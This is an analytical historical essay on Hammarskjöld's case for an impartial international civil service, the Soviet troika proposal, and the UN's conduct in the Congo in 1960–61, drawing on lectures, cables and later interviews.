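The mandates UN members wrote made this modest approach impossible. In 1956 the Security Council told Hammarskjöld to arrange any measures he thought would reduce tension along the armistice lines in Palestine. In 1958 the Assembly asked him to make "such practical arrangements as would adequately help" uphold the Charter's purposes in Lebanon and Jordan. Nobody can carry out instructions like these without political judgement, and he pointed out that the governments knew this when they voted.

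A more precise text would have helped only up to a point. States that agree on a general aim may disagree once someone has to choose a specific measure, and even careful wording may not cover later events. For the Congo, Hammarskjöld adapted some principles from the UN force in Egypt in a report that the Council approved. These principles still left wide gaps, and they gave him little help when the government he was supposed to consult split into rival governments, each with its own supporters among the member states.

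Hammarskjöld agreed that, whenever he could, he must ask the Council or the Assembly what it wanted. But often no answer had a majority, and the members could see this before they met. They then left the matter to him, at his own risk.

Some people argued that Hammarskjöld should in that case do nothing until the organs had decided. He admitted that this would be tempting, since it would spare him criticism, but he objected on legal grounds. A resolution remains in force until the organ that adopted it decides otherwise, and the Secretary-General has a duty to carry it out even if some members dislike the way he does so. Otherwise, a state that had lost the vote could get its way by complaining. He asked whether he should have abandoned the Congo because almost any decision about the force would have offended somebody.

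A further reason, which Hammarskjöld did not give, is that doing nothing also has effects. If ONUC had left the airports open on the night of 5 September, whoever had aircraft would have benefited, including Lumumba, who had Soviet ones. This does not show that ONUC was right to close them, but the official on the spot had no option that would have left both sides' positions unchanged.

His legal argument is weak, however, where he says that the organs could always tell him to stop. In the Security Council, an order to stop needed seven votes, and any permanent member that liked what he was doing could veto it. A great power that had allowed a mandate to pass could then be unable to withdraw it or correct his reading of it. No veto was needed in September 1960, when the Soviet proposal that ONUC give up the airports won only two votes, but the voting rule still supports Khrushchev's complaint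 about the Secretary-General's freedom to act.

### How to leave less to the official's judgement

Hammarskjöld's central claim was that a Secretary-General can settle controversial questions on a truly international basis without a new decision by the UN's organs. He said this did not make him "a kind of delphic oracle" who alone spoke for the international community, since he had several ways to reduce the influence of his own opinions.

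He would start from the principles and purposes of the Charter, which all members had accepted as binding. He maintained that these, though general, are specific enough to matter in concrete cases. He would then turn to the wider body of law that states accept, especially as UN resolutions had expressed it, and to precedents from earlier operations. He would also remember that his own decisions might become precedents.

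When the law gave no answer, Hammarskjöld would try to find out what the members thought. He could privately consult the permanent missions that most governments kept at the UN. For the operations in Egypt and the Congo, he also had advisory committees, whose members represented the governments most directly concerned and held a range of political positions. He said these committees had given him a large part of the guidance he needed. He would also report to the Council and the Assembly as fully as circumstances allowed, and ask them for guidance whenever he had a chance of getting it.

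The lecture contains no worked example of this method. The printed version has a footnote, which the Oxford audience did not hear, citing six UN documents to show how the Charter's principles were applied. Two concern the force in Egypt and four concern the Congo. *Dag Hammarskjold and the Relation of Law to Politics* (Schachter, 1962) reproduced the note after Hammarskjöld's death.

The dispute over Katanga in August 1960 shows roughly how the method was meant to work. Hammarskjöld took the rule against joining internal conflicts from earlier UN practice, announced it before the Council first voted, and went back to the Council when Lumumba rejected his interpretation. Governments therefore had several chances to object, and the Soviet Union and Poland objected.

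The method works much less well in an emergency. ONUC closed the airports on the night Kasavubu and Lumumba fell out, which left little time to consult anyone. The most disputed decisions are likely to be those taken quickly after the facts have changed.

### What is left to conscience

Hammarskjöld acknowledged that these methods did not remove the problem. He expected the remaining choices to be significant enough to cause heated controversy and accusations of bias. He said the problem was ultimately "a question of integrity", or of conscience.

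Hammarskjöld asked the international civil servant for self-control. The official need not be "a neuter" with no sympathies, interests or ideals, but he must know what his sympathies are and check himself carefully so that they do not influence his actions. If he knows that only the organisation's common aims and rules and recognised legal principles have guided him, he has done his duty and can face the criticism.

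At a press conference about two weeks later, Hammarskjöld granted that in a deep sense there may be no neutral individual, because everyone who is worth anything has ideas and ideals that are dear to him. "I would say there is no neutral man," he went on, but a man of integrity could still carry out neutral actions. By neutral action he meant conduct guided by agreed law and aims rather than the official's own preferences.

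Hammarskjöld conceded much of the motive claim, which is that nobody is free of loyalties that sway official acts. He accepted that everyone has loyalties, and he would hardly have demanded such strict self-observation if he had thought them harmless. He denied only that they must prevail. That is enough to block the inference from "no neutral men" to "no impartial civil servants", since people sometimes act against their sympathies, as a referee does when he awards a penalty against the team he supported as a boy.

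But his remedy works only on biases the official notices. Schachter, who admired Hammarskjöld and saw him almost daily during the Congo crisis, described one that Hammarskjöld may have missed in himself. In an interview forty years later, which Weiss (2001) published as *Transcript of Interview of Oscar Schachter*, Schachter said that Hammarskjöld did not consider all cultures equal and could be "quite patronizing about Congolese figures". This is one man's late recollection, and Schachter did not say that the attitude had affected any decision. Still, people often mistake such an attitude for good judgement, so self-examination is a poor way to find it.

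Hammarskjöld's loyalties were also less obvious than the ones Khrushchev accused him of. The British historian Skidelsky (2005), in *Dag Hammarskjold’s Assumptions and the Future of the UN*, attributes to him the outlook of a Swede, whose country had a tradition of neutrality in war and a social democracy somewhere between capitalism and communism. By this account he was not an agent of the West, but he hated the idea of the great powers running the world and wanted to keep the UN apart from their conflict. An official could therefore have no sympathy for Washington and still bring his own politics to the job.

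One of the best-known lines in the lecture is also among the weakest. Hammarskjöld said that if respect for law and truth brings an official into conflict with some interest, the conflict is a sign of his neutrality. This is true as worded, because he assumed that respect for law and truth caused the conflict. But a biased official also comes into conflict with the interests he harms. Governments see only the conflict, so they cannot tell whether the official is neutral or biased.

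### The comparison with a judge

Hammarskjöld thought he was asking nothing unusual of international officials. "Is not every judge professionally under the same obligation?" he asked. The comparison came naturally to him, since his father had presided over a Swedish court of appeal (Bring 2016). His brother Åke had also been registrar and then briefly a judge of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the world court of the League of Nations era.

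Hammarskjöld's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that having opinions disqualifies a person from impartial work. Judges vote, hold religious beliefs and dislike some of the people who appear before them, yet most people still think judges can rule impartially.

Hans Corell, a former Swedish judge who was the UN's chief lawyer from 1994 to 2004, also took the comparison seriously. In *The Dag Hammarskjöld Legacy and Integrity in International Civil Service*, Corell (2020) recognised the judge's duty from his own years on the bench, but he thought that international judges needed even more independence than international civil servants in general. He cited the statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court, which bars judges from holding political or administrative office and from deciding cases in which they previously took part in any capacity. They must also promise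 in open court to be impartial before they start work.

A Secretary-General could not meet those conditions, because his office is political and administrative by design. In the Congo, Hammarskjöld called the Security Council together, recommended military assistance, assembled and directed the force, and then interpreted the mandate under which it acted. A judge with that history would have to stand aside. Hammarskjöld may still have interpreted the mandate correctly, but his interpretation lacked some of the authority that a ruling gets from a judge's distance from the case.

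Hammarskjöld also had no court above him. The International Court can decide disputes only between states that have consented, so Lumumba could not have taken him there over the airports. The Council or the Assembly could have asked the Court for an advisory opinion on the mandate, but such opinions are not binding. When a national judge errs, the loser can usually appeal, and a legislature can change the law for future cases. In the UN, both kinds of correction depended on the same divided organs that had left the question open. Corell raised the old question of who supervises the supervisors even for international judges, whom states have few ways of holding to account, and the problem is more serious for an official who commands troops.

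The way states organised the Court also counts against a simple version of the comparison. They gave it fifteen judges rather than one, all of different nationalities, and a state with no judge of its own nationality on the bench may choose one for its case. Judges chosen this way take the same oath as the others and do not represent their governments, so the arrangement is not a troika. But the states that designed it evidently thought that they needed more than the judges' integrity to trust the Court.

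The comparison shows that a person with loyalties can be expected to act impartially under a rule, but it gives much less reason to think that one person can safely do so while running an operation that no court can review.

### Does the Charter supply a common standard?

One argument against the possibility of an impartial official is that the rival blocs share no standard by which an official's choice could be impartial. Hammarskjöld pointed to the UN Charter, which officials could apply as a judge applies law. The Soviet Union had helped write the Charter and had signed it, so it could not easily dismiss it as somebody else's code of ethics.

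Hammarskjöld had appealed to the same standard against Western powers. On 31 October 1956, while Britain and France were attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal, he told the Security Council that a Secretary-General must not let impartiality degenerate into expediency. A Secretary-General must serve the principles of the Charter, whose aims "must ultimately determine what for him is right and wrong". This standard was inconvenient for two Western permanent members, so it was not simply a Western standard. But this was a fairly easy case, because the United States and the Soviet Union both opposed the attack.

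This is enough to answer Khrushchev's claim that three codes of ethics had nothing in common. It is harder to answer the more modest claim that states may share a standard that does not settle a particular case. When Lumumba and Hammarskjöld disagreed over Katanga, both appealed to decisions of the same Security Council. The split in the Congolese government was an even harder case, because the Charter has no rule for deciding which of two rival leaders is the lawful one.

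When agreed rules leave a gap like this, the official has to decide which principle matters more, and his general outlook may guide him. Skidelsky gives some reason to think this happened with Hammarskjöld. He lists several assumptions behind Hammarskjöld's work that were widely shared but closer to personal beliefs than to findings about the world. For instance, Hammarskjöld did not believe that any alliance of powers could enforce peace, whether or not the Council was blocked, although the founders had written the Charter expecting the great powers to do this together. He preferred mediation and lightly armed forces from middle-ranking states, which may well have been wiser but was still a choice about which parts of the Charter to rely on.

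Bring reports that Hammarskjöld recognised a tension between principles and concrete needs and tried to take account of both. That approach is sensible, but two honest officials could follow it and reach different decisions. The Charter rules out some choices as partial without identifying a single impartial one. I think the lecture establishes no more than this against the standards claim, but the result is still useful because it means governments can argue with the Secretary-General about his reasons and not only about which side he serves.

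### Why should rivals believe it?

Hammarskjöld said least about the claim that rivals can never all trust an official to be fair. He called criticism "unavoidable" and explained how an honest official could bear it, but a government deciding whether to give up its weapons needs to know whether the official is honest.

Some of Hammarskjöld's methods might have helped reassure a hostile government. An official who reports fully and consults widely lets governments see his reasoning and compare it with his later conduct. But Hammarskjöld presented these steps as ways to guide his judgement, and said little about whether they would reassure one.

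Hammarskjöld gave his best answer in the October speech, when he told the delegates that "you, all of you, are the judges" and that no single party could claim that authority. On this view, an official needs the confidence of the members in general, and one government's suspicion does not prove that he has lost it. This standard was workable for the Congo because the Assembly could vote to continue the operation over Soviet doubts, as it had done in September without one vote against. It would not have been enough for general disarmament, because a great power that did not trust the commander of the international force could keep its army.

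Governments had already raised the matter of confidence in 1945, at the UN's Preparatory Commission in London, where one delegation proposed that the Secretariat hire people only with the consent of their own governments. Its delegate argued that the Secretariat needed those governments' confidence, and that officials would be fully international once appointed. Most of the other members refused, because they thought a government could use its say over appointments to put pressure on the Secretary-General. Hammarskjöld rightly described this as a victory for independence, but the majority had put independence ahead of confidence without showing how to obtain both.

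Schachter knew that a good argument could do little against distrust. Early in 1961 he published a legal study of the Congo operation in the *American Journal of International Law* under the name E. M. Miller, using his wife's maiden name. Damrosch's *In Memoriam Oscar Schachter (1915-2003)* quotes an October 1960 letter in which he told one of the journal's editors that he was withholding his name because of Soviet attacks on the impartiality of Hammarskjöld, and especially of the Americans on his staff. He later told Weiss that Hammarskjöld had asked for the pseudonym, that people soon found out who Miller was, and that at least one Soviet delegate criticised the article. A few months after it appeared, Schachter, himself an American, drafted the lecture on why governments could rely on an impartial staff. Soviet diplomats would probably have held his nationality against his reasoning,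 though it does not make the reasoning any weaker.

Schachter also came to think that Hammarskjöld had made matters worse. He recalled that Hammarskjöld spent too much time writing telegrams and speeches and too little with the heads of government who could have helped him, such as Nehru. This was partly because Hammarskjöld was too proud to beg for visits. He made jokes at de Gaulle's expense and called President Kennedy "this young man". In the later interview, Schachter called it a "big miscalculation" to rely on majority support in the Assembly without taking full account of Khrushchev or the White House. Schachter was a loyal colleague speaking in hindsight, and more visits might not have moved Khrushchev. But he identified a gap in the lecture, which is almost entirely about how an official should behave when making a decision alone.

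### The Western critics

Some Western critics, like Khrushchev, wanted governments to have more influence over the UN's staff. They argued that the Secretariat was becoming more internationalist while the member states were becoming less so, and that this growing gap was a cause of tension. They proposed staffing the Secretariat mainly with national officials on loan from their governments, who would not be expected to promote an internationalism that their governments disliked.

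Hammarskjöld accepted borrowing some officials from governments. They brought diplomatic and technical experience, and many had served the UN well. But he objected to making them the bulk of the staff, and suggested that problems would begin if they exceeded about a third. An official who will return to his own government in two years has to think about what it will say of him. The Preparatory Commission had also warned in 1945 that people on temporary release could not be expected to put international interests fully ahead of national ones.

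Hammarskjöld was much angrier in the closing paragraph of the lecture. He found it surprising that anyone would treat the international civil service as a cause of tension, and he warned that giving it up might prove to be "the Munich of international cooperation", a reference to the 1938 agreement in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in the hope of avoiding war. Skidelsky quotes the phrase as evidence that Hammarskjöld did not want the UN to become a place for great-power bargaining. Hammarskjöld may well have held that view, but in the lecture the phrase is about who should staff the Secretariat.

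According to Schachter, the paragraph was aimed at Georges-Picot, a French diplomat who had once worked in the Secretariat and now sat on a committee reviewing it, where he was pressing for more short-term staff from governments. He and Hammarskjöld had fallen out earlier over the Secretariat's most senior posts. Under an informal understanding, eight top officials would in effect represent the main groups of states. Without challenging this openly, Hammarskjöld promoted many other people to the same rank, so that the eight no longer stood out. Georges-Picot protested and, as Schachter remembered it, resigned.

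Schachter thought Georges-Picot had a point. He had worked in the US government, where senators insisted on a fair share of posts for their states, and he had never shared Hammarskjöld's dislike of national representation. Hammarskjöld came from Sweden's homogeneous, non-political civil service and believed he should be the only political officer in the Secretariat. Schachter valued the senior officials as a link with their governments. He thought Hammarskjöld had weakened that link and then had too few ways to talk to the governments that distrusted him.

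## The compromise of one chief with advisers from every bloc

Many neutral governments agreed with part of Khrushchev's complaint and part of Hammarskjöld's answer. They wanted one person to run the UN's executive, but wanted that person to hear from every bloc.

Nehru set out this view on 3 October 1960, at the same morning meeting where Khrushchev defended the troika. According to the United Nations record, Nehru thought the Assembly or the Security Council should set broad policy and the executive should have authority to act within it. He said an operation like ONUC needed frequent and rapid decisions, which an executive that "is split up and pulls in different directions" could not make.

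Nehru did think, though, that the UN's structure had favoured Europe and the Americas from the start and had become more unbalanced as new countries joined. He wanted the executive always to keep the world's different forces in view, and he suggested that the Secretary-General consider what organisational steps this required. But he opposed amending the Charter for the moment, because he thought an amendment would start new quarrels and that members could adapt the UN's machinery without one. If disarmament made progress, several special commissions might handle the new work under the UN.

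This is a good argument against the troika, but it would not have reassured Moscow, because Nehru left it to the Secretary-General, whom the Soviet Union distrusted, to reform his own office.

Other neutral states disliked the troika. The king of Nepal called it "clearly unworkable" at the conference of non-aligned states in Belgrade in September 1961. That month the CIA reported that many African and Asian members recognised that the troika would paralyse the Secretariat. In April the Assembly had held something close to a vote of confidence in the Secretary-General, when it voted on whether a resolution on the Congo should name him as the person to act. Stein (1962), in *Mr. Hammarskjold, the Charter Law and the Future Role*, gives the result as 83 to 11 in favour, with 5 abstentions.

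### Who wanted three deputies

Trygve Lie had proposed three deputy secretaries-general in 1952, before the Soviet troika proposal. They would have been administrators, each supervising a group of departments, and Lie did not link them to blocs. The Assembly never considered his plan, and Hammarskjöld decided against it in 1953 because he thought an extra layer of officials would slow the work down.

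The political version came from a committee of eight experts, chaired by Georges-Picot, the French diplomat who had quarrelled with Hammarskjöld over senior posts. The Assembly had asked for it in 1959, before the Congo crisis, to make the Secretariat cheaper and more efficient. The United Nations published the committee's report of June 1961 in English as *Review of the activities and organization of the Secretariat* (1961) and in Russian as *Обследование деятельности и организации Секретариата* (1961).

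The experts could not agree on how to organize the top of the Secretariat. Roshchin, the Soviet member, wanted the troika, with posts throughout the staff divided equally among the three groups of states. He also objected that seven of the thirteen under-secretaries at headquarters worked in the Secretary-General's offices, where he thought Americans and their allies controlled political affairs. He wanted the Department of Political and Security Council Affairs to direct the execution of the Council's decisions instead. A Soviet official, Georgy Arkadev, headed that department, so this change alone would have given a Soviet citizen a large role in operations like ONUC.

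Alex Quaison-Sackey of Ghana, Omar Loutfi of the United Arab Republic and C. S. Venkatachar of India proposed three deputies who would deal mainly with political and diplomatic work. The Secretary-General would choose well-known public figures, taking account of the world's main political trends, and each would serve only one term. Newspapers took this to mean one deputy from each bloc, as the three experts probably intended. But the blocs would have had no right to name the deputies, and the deputies would have had no power to stop a decision.

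The other four members, including Georges-Picot, preferred no more than eight senior officials directly below the Secretary-General. Each official would run a major area of work, and together they would advise him. Four members supported this plan, three supported the deputies and one supported the troika, so no proposal had a majority.

Its confidential working papers show more of the reasoning. Goodrich (1961), the American member, argued in *General Considerations on Work and Organization of Secretariat* that the Secretary-General needed political guidance and support to keep him out of quarrels that damaged his office. In a paper in the same file, Venkatachar went further and called it an "illusion" that power at headquarters was concentrated in one person. He wanted senior colleagues who could stand beside the Secretary-General and "not be dwarfed by him as his subordinates". He also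 thought that people should be able to see some collective activity at the top, which is relevant to the trust claim because that claim is partly about appearances.

Venkatachar was wrong to call this an illusion, however, because the Charter does give the Secretary-General the authority. A revised draft of the same date described the idea as an "impression based on the provisions of the Charter". Three former presidents of the Assembly, whom Hammarskjöld had consulted separately, warned of a different danger, that three top officials "would tend to become a directorate of three". They suggested adding three more under-secretaries for special political tasks.

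The revised draft set the troika aside because the committee had no power to change the Charter, so it did not address Khrushchev's claim that one person could not be impartial. But it contained a reservation about the political department. The Secretary-General was to keep personal responsibility for UN missions and some other political work unless relations between the permanent members improved or the department's head came from a country that was not a permanent member. The drafters evidently thought that a great power's citizen could not command enough confidence to run a sensitive operation. They accepted something like the trust claim for a department head but assumed that a Secretary-General from a smaller country could win enough trust.

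### Hammarskjöld's counter-offer

Hammarskjöld rejected the Soviet demand for equal thirds in comments dated 30 June 1961. He wrote that it ran counter to the Charter, that many states might not want to be labelled by bloc, and that political groupings had nothing to do with geographical distribution. Equal shares, he added, could not "be justified on grounds of equity" (quoted in Stein). Whether they were equitable depends on whether one counts states or people. The Soviet Union and its allies held nine of the UN's 99 seats, but Khrushchev claimed that the socialist countries had a third of the world's population. Much of that third lived in China, whose communist government had no UN seat.

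He also refused the three deputies. Instead he offered five assistants with political duties and nine with administrative ones, The Press reported in *Plans For Changed U.N. Administration* (1961). One of the five would be American, one would be Soviet, and the other three would come from countries outside any power bloc.

This looks rather like the principle he had just rejected. The CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1961) said that his wording seemed to endorse the concept of three blocs. Hammarskjöld assured the American delegation on 20 July that he was setting no new criteria beyond competence and geography, and he intended to keep the right to appoint the assistants himself. I think he was really defending this right, which would let him include someone from every side without letting any side claim the post as its own.

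### Six weeks without a Secretary-General

Hammarskjöld died on 18 September 1961, when his aircraft crashed near Ndola in Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, on the way to a meeting with Tshombe. The Charter did not provide for anyone to take over. Ball, a senior State Department official, told Kennedy in a memorandum, *The Problem of a Successor to Secretary-General Hammarskjold*, that Moscow had announced it would accept no one as Secretary-General, not even Arkadev. He warned that if the members did nothing, the UN might disintegrate or end up with "a de facto troika arrangement", presumably because the senior officials would have to run it together.

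The United States wanted the General Assembly alone to appoint one provisional head with all of Hammarskjöld's powers. This would have avoided a Soviet veto by bypassing the Security Council's recommendation, but its legality was doubtful. India, Ireland and the Scandinavian countries agreed with the Soviet Union that the Council must act. Mongi Slim of Tunisia, the American choice for the post, also insisted on going to the Council first.

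In his speech to the Assembly on 25 September, Kennedy pointed out that even a troika, a Russian carriage or sleigh drawn by three horses, has only one driver. TIME reported that early in October he gave Gromyko a copy of a Russian fable in which a swan, a pike and a crayfish fail to move a wagon. The remark and the fable both illustrate Nehru's point about efficiency, but they do not answer Khrushchev's complaint that a single Secretary-General would always belong to another side.

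By then the Soviet position was changing. Moscow had first suggested that three serving under-secretaries take over together: Arkadev, the American Ralph Bunche and the Indian Chakravarthi Narasimhan. On 1 October it published a milder proposal, which the Associated Press described in *Soviet 'Troika' Plan Dropped* (1961). One man would head the Secretariat until April 1963, when Hammarskjöld's term would have ended. He would have three deputies, one each from the United States, the Soviet Union and Asia or Africa. The Soviet delegation denied that the deputies would have a veto. But the chief would have to work with them daily and "seek to achieve mutual agreement" on major questions, and American delegates said privately that Moscow might later interpret this as a veto.

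The two governments soon settled on U Thant, Burma's ambassador to the UN, who had attacked the troika because he saw it as a way of weakening the organisation. The United Nations' *U Thant*, a chapter in a history of the Secretariat, describes a meeting at which Gromyko told Thant and Frederick Boland, the Irish ambassador, that Moscow would not insist on the troika if the Secretary-General came from a non-Western country.

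The United States and the Soviet Union then argued for about four weeks over his assistants. The Soviet Union wanted three, whom he would have to consult, and the United States wanted five, whom he could consult if he chose. The Soviet Union then offered four, from the United States, the Soviet Union, Africa and Latin America. The United States insisted on a fifth from Western Europe, and the Soviet Union replied that there would then have to be six or seven, to include Eastern Europe. Britain was willing to accept seven, but the State Department held out for five. Both sides seem to have expected the assistants to have real influence, since it is hard to see why the number mattered so much if they were only going to give advice.

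Thant would not take orders from any government about his appointments. When France pressed him to make a particular French official his chief of staff, he replied that France was free to veto his candidacy. On 1 November the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, broke the deadlock by suggesting that Thant decide the number of advisers himself. The Security Council recommended Thant unanimously on 3 November, and the Assembly appointed him Acting Secretary-General that afternoon by 103 votes to none, for a term ending on 10 April 1963, according to the United Nations' *Questions Relating to Organs, Membership and Charter*.

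### What each side gave up

The Soviet Union gave up the three-person executive, the duty to seek agreement, and its demand that the Security Council decide the number and names of the advisers. But it kept its veto over the appointment, and Thant named Arkadev as an adviser in his acceptance speech. The United States gave up appointment by the Assembly alone, its preferred candidate, and its insistence on five assistants. In return it got a single head who was free to act. The Soviet Union conceded more, since Hammarskjöld had already offered it a political assistant in the summer.

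The CIA thought that Western opposition to the troika might have helped to move Moscow, as might pressure from African and Asian members, who had been promoting Hammarskjöld's five-assistant plan. But the Soviet Union may have been ready to settle much earlier. In March 1961, according to The Press in *Soviet Plans For New U.N. Chief* (1961), unnamed sources said that Moscow would drop the troika if an African or Asian neutralist replaced Hammarskjöld. Gromyko's later offer makes the report more credible. If it was right, Soviet diplomats were offering to accept a neutral Secretary-General three weeks before Khrushchev told Lippmann that there were no neutral men.

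The choice of Thant also counts against the strongest form of the trust claim. The CIA considered him "broadly pro-Western in outlook", and the American embassy in Rangoon described him as a strong anti-communist, yet Moscow voted for him. However, accepting someone is not quite the same as trusting him, and the Soviet Union was taking that risk for only seventeen months.

### Was consultation a weaker veto?

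TIME called compulsory consultation "a vestigial veto", which was close to the American negotiators' view. They had reason to worry about the Soviet wording. A chief who must seek agreement fulfills his duty by trying, even if he fails, but a government whose deputy objected could always say he had not tried hard enough and treat his decision as unlawful. In August 1960 the Soviet Union had denied that Hammarskjöld's interpretation of his mandate had legal force, and it later refused to pay its share of the Congo operation, as did France.

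Delay could have much the same effect. On the night ONUC closed the Congo's airports, a deputy who sided with Lumumba would only have needed to keep asking for meetings until more of Lumumba's troops had landed.

But this objection is much weaker against a duty to hear advisers than against a duty to seek their agreement. If the Secretary-General had to hear the advisers within a few hours and could then decide alone, no bloc could stop him. The Americans were right about the October text, but they were wrong if they thought that any required consultation must become a veto.

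The case for consultation is that a suspicious government would not have to rely on guesses about the Secretary-General's motives. An adviser from its own bloc hears his reasons before he decides, and can object while there is still time to change the decision. This does not require anyone to believe that he is impartial.

The compromise is hard to reconcile with Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN officials to take instructions from governments. A Soviet adviser who kept to the spirit of that rule could not act as Moscow's informant, and one who did report to Moscow would soon be told nothing important. He could still send a signal by staying or resigning, but that would reassure Moscow only if it trusted him, and it might not if the Secretary-General had picked him.

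Consultation also lets a government be heard without making it responsible for the result, so the government can more easily denounce the decision afterwards. Hammarskjöld had noticed this problem with his advisory committee on the Congo, whose members had no formal responsibility for policy. In December 1960 he invited the Security Council to consider arrangements under which member states would formally share responsibility for daily decisions there, though without "some kind of stultifying control" (quoted in Stein).

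Thant's advisers were not a serious test of any of this. He appointed eight, from the United States, the Soviet Union, Brazil, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Nigeria and the United Arab Republic. They met about once a month, and within a year he had quietly let the meetings lapse, according to the United Nations history, which calls them "a sop to political pressures". The Soviet Union still voted to keep him in November 1962, though its ambassador maintained that only a troika matched reality. This suggests that Thant's own conduct had reassured Moscow more than the meetings. But Moscow still wanted to be consulted, and in 1966 it asked for an advisory board and complained that its under-secretary was never invited to the Secretary-General's floor.

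Advisers without a veto may be enough when member states can still correct a bad decision by changing the mandate or choosing another chief at the end of a short term. They would have given much less protection to the Soviet Union in the situation Khrushchev had in mind, where the country had disarmed and its adviser might learn that UN troops were coming but have no way to stop them.

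## Was the UN impartial in the Congo?

Khrushchev's main evidence that an official's loyalties influence his official acts was ONUC's conduct in 1960. The United States has since declassified many of its cables about private talks with Hammarskjöld, and historians have studied Belgian and UN archives, so researchers can now check much of what Khrushchev alleged.

A charge of bias can mean that UN officials intended to help one side, or that they helped it unintentionally. There may also have been nothing they could do that would have left both sides equally well off, in which case unequal effects reveal little about the officials. Hammarskjöld's idea of neutral action concerns intentions, while Lumumba and his allies complained at least as much about effects. In *The United Nations, international peacekeeping and the question of ‘impartiality’*, the political scientist David Gibbs defined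 impartiality as the extent to which peacekeepers act in the interests of international peace and security, and not of particular states or other outsiders. That definition is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether to judge peacekeepers by their purposes or their results.

### Katanga and the Belgian troops

ONUC stayed out of Katanga until mid-August 1960 because Hammarskjöld held that he could not fight his way in. It then entered on terms that left Tshombe in power. According to the United Nations yearbook, Hammarskjöld thought Katanga's leaders feared that UN troops would put them under the central government's control, and he told the Security Council on 6 August that the difficulty did not lie in Belgium's stated attitude or the province's wish to secede.

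In private Hammarskjöld was harder on Belgium. The US State Department's *167. Telegram From the Mission at the United Nations* contains his account, a day later, of a talk with Pierre Wigny, the Belgian foreign minister. Hammarskjöld had complained that Belgian officers were taking orders from the Katangese authorities against the UN. He told Wigny that Belgium had not instigated events in Katanga but was responsible for not preventing them. He may have been tactful in public because he wanted Belgium to leave quietly, as a mediator might. But Lumumba had some reason to think, from what Hammarskjöld said in public, that he was making excuses for Belgium.

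The memorandum of 10 August set out what ONUC would do in Katanga. The UN would not carry the central government's officials or soldiers into the province against the provincial government's wishes, and would give them no special protection there. Hammarskjöld applied the same limits to Katanga in its dealings with the central government. The terms were even-handed on paper but suited Tshombe in practice, because Lumumba needed to get into Katanga and Tshombe only had to keep him out.

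Ludo De Witte, the Belgian author of *The Assassination of Lumumba*, argued in a December 2001 letter to The New York Review of Books that Katanga's secession cost the Congo two thirds of its income and that the UN's delay gave Belgium time to build up Tshombe's regime. He also accused Hammarskjöld of guaranteeing that Belgian troops could stay if they put on Katangese uniforms.

The American cables give little support to the idea of a deal. In August Hammarskjöld told the US mission that he would talk to Tshombe about deploying UN troops but would accept no conditions and make no agreements, according to the US State Department's *170. Telegram From the Mission at the United Nations*. Early in September he was still protesting to Brussels about 650 paratroopers and two gunboats that had stayed in the Congo despite Belgian assurances. But he doubted that Belgium would withdraw its officers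 from Katanga's forces, so he foresaw much of the result De Witte blames him for.

Hammarskjöld also could not put all the responsibility on the Council, because on 8 August he had asked it for principles that would keep the UN out of the Congo's constitutional quarrel. The Congo's own delegate agreed at that meeting that Hammarskjöld's position was the only way out of the deadlock, but Lumumba rejected the detailed version a week later.

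### Who closed the airports and the radio station?

Andrew Cordier, an American who had long served in the Secretariat, was temporarily in charge in Leopoldville when Kasavubu dismissed Lumumba on 5 September. UN representatives under him closed the airports to all but UN flights and shut down the radio station. Hammarskjöld told the UN Security Council on 9 September, "I was not consulted, but I fully endorse the action taken." He argued that a radio war between the two leaders could have set off fighting that ONUC could not control, and that the UN needed the airports to carry out its mandate whatever happened. He said his staff could not have consulted anyone without taking sides in the constitutional dispute.

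Brian Urquhart, a British UN official who was in Leopoldville at the time, remembered a different reason for closing the airports. In a reply to De Witte, he wrote that people feared Soviet transport planes at Stanleyville, Lumumba's political base, would fly in troops to fight the capital's garrison. Cordier wanted to keep the army where it was. A force ordered to prevent disorder had good grounds for this, but Cordier was guarding against something only Lumumba's side was likely to do. The reason Hammarskjöld gave the Council, which concerned the UN's own flights, sounded more neutral.

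Washington had wanted the same measure. In the US State Department's *197. Telegram From the Department of State*, sent a few days earlier, officials concluded that Hammarskjöld's aims in the Congo were "parallel with our own". They told their UN mission to ask him how the UN could stop Lumumba's forces from landing in Katanga, and they wanted as many airports as possible under UN control. The instructions don't show that Hammarskjöld agreed to any of this, and the mission's report of its talk with him on 5 September mentions no American request about airports.

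According to the US State Department's *198. Telegram From the Mission at the United Nations*, an American diplomat was leaving Hammarskjöld's office one evening when a cable arrived from Cordier with three notes from Kasavubu. In them, Kasavubu asked the UN to guard his office and home, take charge of law and order, and close every airfield in the country. Hammarskjöld showed the diplomat the only instruction he had sent Cordier since the crisis broke, which was that UN forces were already responsible for law and order.

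Hammarskjöld's statement that nobody consulted him was probably true in a narrow sense. Urquhart recalled that the closures surprised him, but also that he had authorised Cordier to take urgent measures if authority broke down. Hammarskjöld therefore knew that Kasavubu, one of the two rivals, wanted the airfields closed, and he left Cordier free to close them. He did not mention Kasavubu's request when he explained the closures to the Council. The radio station stayed open until the next day, so there would have been time for at least one cable.

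Cordier also had some warning. Ileo visited him the night before the dismissal, and Hammarskjöld was sure that Cordier had guessed from this talk that something would happen. Urquhart added that Kasavubu approached Cordier beforehand, and that Cordier refused to associate the UN with any move against Lumumba. But the American ambassador, Clare Timberlake, reported in the US State Department's *200. Telegram From the Embassy in the Congo* that Lumumba told him the dismissal had been completely unexpected. Apparently nobody at the UN had warned Lumumba, and this silence helped Kasavubu, though a warning would have favoured Lumumba instead.

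Lumumba complained to Timberlake that Ghanaian soldiers under a white officer had tried to keep him off the air, and that the UN had refused to let General Lundula's plane land on its way from Stanleyville. Lundula landed across the river in Brazzaville and reached the capital anyway. Kasavubu also lost access to the radio station, and Timberlake protested. But Kasavubu had friends in the Brazzaville government, which had its own radio station, and he did not need to fly troops in.

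The closures were short. The United Nations (1960) reported that by 13 September the radio was working normally and leaders were free to speak on it. Lumumba soon asked for stronger UN guards at the station and the airfield. However, parliament had voted on the dismissals in the meantime, and Lumumba and Kasavubu had been competing for the support of the public and the army. Lumumba was the better speaker, so a week off the air was a real loss to him.

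Hammarskjöld also helped Kasavubu in the Council, perhaps without meaning to. He said his staff had orders to do nothing that would pass judgement on either man's position. But in the same speech he said the constitution allowed the president to dismiss the prime minister, if ministers countersigned the order, and did not allow the prime minister to dismiss the president. Urquhart thought this was legally correct, and it may have been. But the lower house had just annulled both dismissals, and Hammarskjöld was publicly saying which rival had acted lawfully.

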